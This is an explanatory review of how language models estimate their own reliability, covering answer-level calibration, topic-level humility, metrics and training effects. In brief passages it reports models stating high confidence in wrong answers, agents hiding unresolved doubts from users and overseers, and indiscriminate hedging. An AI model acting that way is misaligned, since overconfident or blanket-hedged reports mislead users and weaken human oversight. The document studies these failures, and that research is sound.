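# Topic-level epistemic humility and answer-level calibration in language models

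## Two questions about a model's reliability

A language model's mistakes often read as fluently as its correct answers, so users and developers would like the model itself to estimate how far to trust it. They can ask it "How sure are you of this answer?" or "How many of 100 questions on this topic would you get right?" A topic here means a recognisable kind of question or task, such as contract law or chart reading.

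The replies can come apart. Suppose a model sits a test of 100 contract-law questions and gets 70 right. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right; it gives 50% to the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Its confidence in individual answers agrees with the share that are right, which is what answer-level calibration means. Yet before the test, when somebody asked for its likely score, the same model replied 90. (Averaging its 100 confidence figures would have produced the correct 70, but at that point it had no figures to average.)

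Suppose a second model also gets 70 right. Before the test it forecast a score of 70, so its topic-level self-assessment, its advance estimate of how accurate it will be on questions about a given topic, is perfect. But it puts 90% on every answer, right or wrong, so its confidence in single answers is useless for deciding which ones to recheck. The second model's forecast would be more useful to a law firm deciding whether to hand over contract work at all, while the first model's percentages would be more useful to a lawyer who already has the answers.

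### How and when to ask

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can treat the probability of the letter the model picks as the model's confidence. Open-ended answers require a different method, because one answer can be worded in many ways and the probability of a particular wording is weak evidence of whether the answer is true. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the usual method, P(True). The researcher has the model answer the question, asks it in a second prompt whether that answer is true, and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as replies.

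A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to choose one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without any reasoning. In the studies that Steyvers and Peters review, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models.

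The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. Steyvers and Peters compare this to Asher Koriat's theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, P(True) and agreement across repeated answers. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 100 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and gave a confidence in the same reply. A second call estimated P(True) for that answer, and three more calls asked the question from scratch. With three repeats, the agreement score is coarse because it can take only four values. The models also made too few errors for the test to reveal much. After an audit of the scoring, which dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries,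 DeepSeek had nine wrong answers and Sonnet eight. The audit raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet, so automatic scoring alone could have made a perfectly calibrated model look four or five points overconfident.

A confidence figure from any of these methods may also not behave like a probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) elicited confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when options were presented as the user's answer, and from roughly 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. The figures therefore depend on whose answer it supposedly is, as well as on the evidence for it.

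Self-assessments also differ in when the model is asked. A topic-level self-assessment is an estimate the model makes before it sees any question, using only the topic's name or description. A pre-answer prediction is its estimate, after seeing a particular question but before answering it, that it will get that question right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) obtains one by printing the question and its options, followed by a cue for a percentage where the cue for an answer would normally be. The model never answers in that prompt, so its accuracy is measured with a separate one. After answering, the model can also inspect its answer, and the ten-class prompt described above shows it its earlier choice along with the question.

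*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) contains prompts for both of the later moments. One includes only the question and requires a yes or no prediction of whether a named model will respond correctly. Another also includes the response and requires a short analysis followed by a percentage. The named model can be different from the one making the prediction, so good performance on these prompts is not by itself a sign of self-knowledge.

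The timing of a question and its scope are separate choices. Researchers can ask for an estimate of the total score before or after a test, and the psychologists who first compared the two questions in people asked for it afterwards.

### The same distinction in people

In 1979, the developmental psychologist John Flavell distinguished what people know about their own abilities from what they notice while doing a task. Knowing that one is bad at mental arithmetic is metacognitive knowledge, while sensing halfway through a sum that something has gone wrong is a metacognitive experience. *Metacognition in psychology*, a later review, calls the distinction classic and lists strategies as a further facet. Topic-level self-assessment is closer to metacognitive knowledge, and confidence in an answer just given is closer to metacognitive experience.

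In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) put both of the opening questions to the same people. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 two-choice questions. They gave a confidence between 50% and 100% after each answer, and after each block of 50 they estimated how many they had got right. In one block, made up of typical general-knowledge quiz questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time but their confidence averaged 66.7%, so they were clearly overconfident. Their estimated totals, however, averaged only 1.2 questions out of 50 too low. Some of that accuracy comes from averaging, since 44 students guessed too low and 35 too high, but the estimates showed no general lean towards overconfidence.

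In the other six blocks, the pattern reversed. The questions asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers drew the cities at random from all those with populations above 100,000. Participants' average confidence, 70.8%, almost perfectly matched the 71.7% of questions they answered correctly, but they underestimated their total number of correct answers by about 9 out of 50.

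Gigerenzer and colleagues explain both results by what students compare each question to. To judge which of two cities is larger, a student uses a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. Where that cue applies, it picks the larger city 91% of the time. Confidence based on it is about right for city pairs in general, but too high for pairs that a quiz-setter has chosen because they mislead. To guess how many answers they got right, the student thinks of past quizzes, which had many misleading questions. The guess is therefore about right for an ordinary quiz but too low for a random sample.

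Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a rival explanation in 1992. As quoted in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), they argued that confidence in a single answer depends mainly on the balance of arguments for and against it, whereas an estimate of how many answers are correct is likely to rest on the difficulty of the task, the judge's knowledge, or past experience with similar problems. On this account, people give too much weight to how strongly the evidence points one way and too little to its quality, so they are overconfident when the evidence is striking but poor. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, whose warmth tends to count for more than the writer's credibility.

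The two accounts disagree about hard questions drawn at random. Gigerenzer's theory predicts no overconfidence on them, but Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996) that the data refute this. When Griffin and Tversky asked which of two randomly drawn American states had the larger population, confidence averaged 75% and accuracy 68%. In a survey of about 25 data sets with random sampling, all five with accuracy of 65% or lower showed overconfidence, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence. Part of this relation is arithmetic, as Brenner and colleagues concede, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, but it is still evidence against the claim that selection alone explains overconfidence. The Konstanz experiment controlled for difficulty with a subset of city questions exactly as hard as the quiz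 questions, and overconfidence reappeared in that subset. But those questions were selected for being hard, so the result is consistent with either theory.

People's estimates of their total scores are also not always as accurate as the quiz block suggests. Kahneman and Tversky cite an earlier study by May in which students got 72% of questions right, with an average confidence of 81%, but estimated their total at only 63%. Fleisig and Zakay (2014), in *The confidence-frequency effect*, found 70.9% right, 76.9% average confidence and an estimated total of 57.3%. Estimated totals are regularly lower than average confidence, but their accuracy varies from test to test.

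One reason may be that people forget their lucky guesses. Fleisig and Zakay propose that people count the answers they were sure of, add about half of their pure guesses and ignore the rest. Someone with three sure answers, four guesses and three answers at 70% would then estimate 5 out of 10, although the confidences add up to 7.1. If so, a total given after a test is partly a crude sum over single answers, which makes it weaker evidence of any separate knowledge of the topic.

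Brenner and colleagues also tested whether asking about frequencies is enough to remove overconfidence. They gave students a short personality profile. Half the students predicted how one person with that profile had answered a questionnaire, and half estimated what percentage of all such people had given each answer. The two groups gave almost the same figures, which averaged 72.1%, while accuracy averaged 59.6%. This suggests that the evidence behind a judgment matters more than its format, although the students were judging other people's answers rather than their own scores.

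The idea most likely to carry over to language models is that a question about one answer and a question about a topic can draw on different evidence, so a model's replies to the two need not agree. The dispute over selected questions also applies to models, since test makers often pick questions because models fail them. The timing differs, because the students estimated their total just after answering the questions, while a model forecasts its accuracy on a topic before answering any.

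### What "epistemic humility" means

In virtue epistemology, philosophers judge thinkers by character traits that help them reach the truth, such as carefulness and open-mindedness. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes an account of humility from this tradition, particularly from Linda Zagzebski and from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood. On this account, humility means recognising the limits of one's cognition and asserting no more than one's position allows. Applied to a program, "humility" describes a disposition in its output, without any claim about a mind.

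DeVilling insists that calibration is not humility. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", it will still mislead its users 30% of the time. This example depends on the model hiding its confidence, and the criticism would not apply if it printed "70%" beside each answer. On this reading, humility concerns what the model tells its users.

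Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, use the term in yet another sense. They study how agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search, respond when the evidence they find contradicts what the model already believed, or when two sources disagree. A humble agent identifies the conflict, takes a further step to try to resolve it, and tells the user in its final answer if doubt remains. Some agents with high accuracy noticed conflicts but then gave wrong final answers without expressing any doubt. A prompt that encouraged humility often made agents admit doubt more, but with some loss of accuracy. To guard against indiscriminate flagging, the scoring takes marks from agents that report conflicts in tasks that contain none.

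Topic-level epistemic humility, unlike either of these usages, concerns topics. It means correctly judging which topics one is unreliable in, and speaking and acting accordingly. This takes both knowledge and conduct. A model that correctly forecasts 55% accuracy on contract law, then drafts a contract without mentioning it, has only the knowledge. Humility also doesn't mean low confidence, so a model that reads charts correctly 95% of the time should say so and proceed with the task.

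A model that hedges equally about everything therefore does not show topic-level humility. If a model is right on 95% of chart questions and 55% of contract questions but estimates 75% for both, its average estimate is right, but users can't tell from its estimates which kind of question it handles better. The same problem arises when a model ends every reply with advice to consult a professional. Readers soon skip the advice, even on the contract questions where they need it.

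Such failures do the most harm in scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check fully. Sun and colleagues observe that people typically inspect only the final answer of an agent's long run of work, so they never see a doubt that was lost along the way. A supervisor with 1,000 pieces of work and time to read 50 has to decide which topics to look into and then which pieces to read within each topic. The same model may be a good guide to one of these choices and a poor guide to the other.

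## Confidence in a single answer

Answer-level calibration means that P(right | confidence = p) = p for every confidence level p that the model uses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 70% was the correct confidence level for it.

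### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two of those are right. Its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

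Here k runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, nₖ is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total. The gaps in the example are 10 and 20 points in groups of equal size, so ECE is 0.15. When confidence figures vary more, researchers sort them into bins, commonly ten or fifteen, and the choice of bins affects the result. For example, if five answers at 81% confidence are all right and three of five answers at 89% are right, ECE is 0.24 when the two groups are kept separate. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%, so ECE drops to 0.05.

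The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

For the ten answers, the Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225, and lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

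In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives these terms by comparing the original forecasts with two alternatives. The first replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, so 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 40%, and has a Brier score of 0.20. The second gives every answer the overall accuracy of 60% and scores 0.24. Reliability is the original score minus the first alternative's score, 0.225 − 0.20 = 0.025, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the second alternative's score minus the first's, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Uncertainty is the second alternative's score, 0.24, which equals a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

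Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

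The table adds two extreme cases, each with seven right answers out of ten.

| Confidence given | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 70% on all ten (seven right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on seven (all right), 95% on three (all wrong) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1 |

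Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. The second gives 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones, so it discriminates perfectly but has a worse Brier score. Someone with time to recheck only three answers should still prefer the second model, because its three lowest confidence scores are on the three wrong answers.

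### Why ECE is not enough

*CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that is right 70% of the time, for example, could always report 70% confidence. This is the standard objection to reporting expected calibration error (ECE) alone. In practice, some correction methods tested in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) flattened the confidence scores so much that ECE came close to zero, so the paper did not highlight the best ECE in those comparisons.

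*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in models whose confidence is nearly the same for every answer. ECE then mostly reflects accuracy. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 on a test where it gets 70% right and 0.03 on a test where it gets 92% right. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either test, so a falling ECE may show only that models are getting more questions right.

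AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the level of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful than calibration measures for deployment. That is fair when a user reads "95%" beside an answer and acts on it, but only the order of the answers by confidence matters when deciding which ones to recheck.

Papers also confuse calibration with discrimination. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports that calibration stays stable as models shrink, but its "Calibration-AUC" is AUROC, so the result concerns discrimination. On 1,531 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, GPT-4.1 got at most 64% right and the small Ministral-3-3B at most 36%. GPT-4.1's best AUROC was 0.62, while Ministral's was 0.72. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,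 GPT-4.1 did better, with 0.71 against 0.62. These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because each is the best of nine scoring methods on the same data, but they provide no evidence that the more accurate model generally discriminates better.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that none of these measures show whether confidence changes with the wording of a question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, switching to an equivalent prompt when asking for confidence in the same answer moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. A system that sends low-confidence answers to a human could therefore send some answers, or not, because of the prompt alone.

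### How overconfident current models are

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Independent tests show large differences between models.

*ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

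That benchmark is of limited use because the Brier score includes the uncertainty term. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 60% right and gives 60% to every answer scores 0.24, so it would also be "worse than random". A fairer comparison is with a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so a constant confidence would score 0.143, and the model improved on that by 0.04 by varying its confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for a constant confidence. The volunteer's confidence was therefore considerably more informative, although this is the result of only one person.

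In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol assigned at least 90% confidence to nearly all its answers. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and was close to calibrated in the same condition.

The gap was much larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to settle open conjectures in geometric analysis and to state its probability of settling each one. (This is the probability of solving a problem rather than of a given answer being right, but the same measures apply.) The model settled nine of the 87 problems that survived an audit, or 10.3%, while its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%. ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference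 between those two percentages, so the model must have been overconfident at almost every level it used. AUROC was 0.714, so it still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled, although an AUROC based on nine successes is imprecise.

Older models were also overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy on newly generated reasoning questions by 20 to 60 points. People who answered a sample of the questions overestimated their own accuracy by 4 points.

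### Whose answer it is

A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it is judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six open-weight models were more confident in MMLU answers presented as their own than in the same answers presented as a user's. The difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal classes, and ECE was higher by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 8, 11 and 22 points.

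Because these figures cover all four options of each question, most of the "own" answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of attribution, but the rise in ECE may be larger than in ordinary use. When the models had generated the answers themselves, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the difference in confidence was still 10 to 20 points on average. A simple remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence in it. The models were less confident in the user's answer even though sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users, might be expected to make them more confident in it.

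### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities

Studies differ on which signal is best. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement among three further answers had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, because the models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. P(True) discriminated about as well as stated confidence, but for DeepSeek it averaged 78% when accuracy was 91%.

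*Confidence Comes from Experience* used ten samples instead of three. Stated confidence won on three of four models:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, ten samples | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

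Stated confidence did less well in the paper's other two comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.75.

Müller and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions by up to 20 open-weight models. Only agreement among ten answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and P(True) was often close to 100% whether or not the answer was right. A fourth method multiplied the confidences of all the tokens in a response, so the product approached zero for any long answer.

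Some of the difference comes from the models, since Müller and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, many of them older. Their summary measure may explain more. It correlates confidence with accuracy across bins, giving a bin with a handful of answers the same weight as a bin with thousands. This penalizes stated confidence, which seldom falls in the lower bins. For recent large models, stated confidence looks like the better first choice, and it doesn't require generating extra answers. Agreement between answers is a reasonable alternative for smaller models, except where they repeat the same misconception.

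### Why post-training can disturb calibration

A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In 2022, an Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report later showed that calibration got worse after post-training.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the result for base models to open-ended answers. They drew 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. Across more than 650 evaluations with trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated,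 including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in some set, but is right only 60% of the time. It could then predict text better by moving some probability away from that meaning whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its prediction error. They then assume that training finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

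This predicts that a model will be miscalibrated when it reasons step by step, because it often can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when many samples disagreed with it. Müller and colleagues found that agreement among samples was well calibrated after long reasoning, which seems to conflict with this result. Their correlation measure can't resolve the conflict, because correlation can be high even when confidence is too low throughout.

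The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones was much less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format by giving base and post-trained models the same plain prompt. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised ECE by 13.1 points, and adding the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7. The increase varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

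Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can have a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its overconfidence grew. They argue that the reward pushes a model to put all its probability on a single correct response, and that this certainty carries over to new questions where the response is wrong. Their proof overstates the first step, since any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same reward, but the reward also gives the model no reason to keep probability on more than one response.

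When training rewards only the answer, a model can state any confidence without affecting its reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore considers rewards that also score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. In tests by Ma and colleagues on a mathematics competition, that approach improved calibration but reduced accuracy. They instead rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which cut expected calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that changing the shape of the reward function can make models overconfident or underconfident.

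### What recalibration repairs

Developers can also correct the model's confidence figures afterwards, without changing the model. They collect answers whose correctness they know, see how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and adjust its later figures to match. In the ten-answer example, 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 40%. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.20, but AUROC stays at 0.71 because the answers' ranking by confidence has not changed. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can always enforce reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

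Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, fits a single number T. Setting T = 2 replaces the odds for a confidence figure with their square root, so 99% becomes 91% and 95% becomes 81%. This preserves the order of the figures, as *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes. It also never moves a figure from above 50% to below it. No value of T could bring an average of 62% on open conjectures down to the 10% that the model settled. That requires a second parameter that shifts all the figures down, as in Platt scaling.

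The data for fitting the correction must be separate from the data for testing it. Five answers are too few to show that a stated confidence of 90% corresponds to 80% accuracy. If every confidence figure occurs only once, replacing each with its observed outcome gives a perfect Brier score but is useless for new questions. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting the Brier score on a single sample overstates the possible gain from recalibration. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) avoids this by fitting T on a random half of the questions and measuring ECE on the other half, repeating the procedure 20 times.

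Recalibration can't help when the scores contain no information. If a model gives every answer 99% confidence, the best correction replaces 99% with the model's average accuracy, which is the constant forecast again. Müller and colleagues make this point about models whose token probabilities have collapsed. A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it, so one fitted to a mixture of topics can be right on average but wrong within each topic.

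## Predicting success on a question before answering it

A model can predict whether it will answer a question correctly before attempting it. This prediction is made in advance, like topic-level self-assessment, but is about a single question, like answer-level confidence. It is most useful when attempts take a lot of time or resources, or when failures do damage. For example, a software agent may work for an hour before anyone discovers that it can't do the task.

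*CALIBER* argues that training should match a model's confidence before reasoning to how likely the model is to solve the question, and its confidence afterwards to whether its actual answer is right. If a model gets a question right in six of every ten attempts, its confidence before an attempt should be 60%. After it answers, its confidence should ideally be close to 100% if the answer is right and close to 0% if it is wrong.

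Predictions made before answering can't be as accurate as the best possible confidence estimates made afterward. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each question in a large test correctly, no advance forecast could be expected to beat a Brier score of 0.24 or an AUROC of 0.5, although confidence in the finished answers could still be perfect. Advance predictions can separate successes from failures only to the extent that the model is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others.

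### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named both kinds of estimate. P(True), the method described earlier, concerns one proposed answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, whatever answer it gives. They describe P(True) as a question about the world, because whether Thomas Jefferson was the third US president does not depend on who answers. P(IK) is a question about the model, since different models know different things. (They concede that a model might learn how hard questions are in general instead, a possibility that needs its own tests.)

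The researchers studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as programs than for short ones. Smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the model classifying them.

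The researchers had to train the model to estimate P(IK). They first tried asking it in words, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but saw no major gains on unfamiliar tasks in early experiments. They then added a value head, a small component that outputs a single probability. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know", which pushed the value head towards an output of 67%. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head.

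These labels measure how often the model succeeds, which can differ from what it knows. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the tasks in the first four rows. Neither training set included GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

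| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Kadavath and colleagues describe the model's generalization to new tasks as partial. The order of its estimates carried over better than their level did. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems by its chance of success even more accurately than it ranked trivia questions, perhaps because large numbers make a problem visibly harder. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as when the training data included arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low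 estimates to everything and scored 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but on GSM8K it went from underconfident to overconfident after the broader training.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For the question "What states rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. An estimate based only on a topic's name can't account for such information.

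### Predicting success on coding tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked models to state their chance of success as a percentage. They ran three experiments with programming tasks.

The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. The prompt asked the model to predict its success without solving the task, and warned that failing after a positive prediction would be a very serious mistake. A separate prompt then had the model attempt the task. Every model tested from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most had AUROCs above 0.5, so their estimates separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence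 fell and AUROC tended to rise as the models became more capable. Even so, most Claude models discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, the model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. It gained $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and got nothing if it declined. It could see its earlier decisions and their results. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered. To obtain this balance, the researchers combined 271 tasks that all the models had solved with 193 that all of them had failed, adjusting the selection for two models released later. A model could therefore choose well just by recognising tasks that are hard for every model.

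Some models earned more with experience, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer. Its AUROC had not improved, so its profit came from accepting fewer contracts rather than identifying solvable tasks more accurately. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned roughly nothing. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, despite the failures in its record. Models were also instructed to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, so part of the change may come from following that advice.

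In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, although the researchers had expected them to as the models became familiar with each problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first tool call.

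Progress on a problem can make a model's estimates of its own success worse, as it did for the Sonnet models. At first, their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which raised AUROC. It then rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, until AUROC was below its starting value. Several of these models gave better estimates again when asked to reflect on the code they had submitted. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did no better than the others.

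The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. Overconfidence about hard tasks seems to persist in newer models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, for example, greatly overestimated its chances of settling the open conjectures described earlier.

### How rational decisions can still be poor

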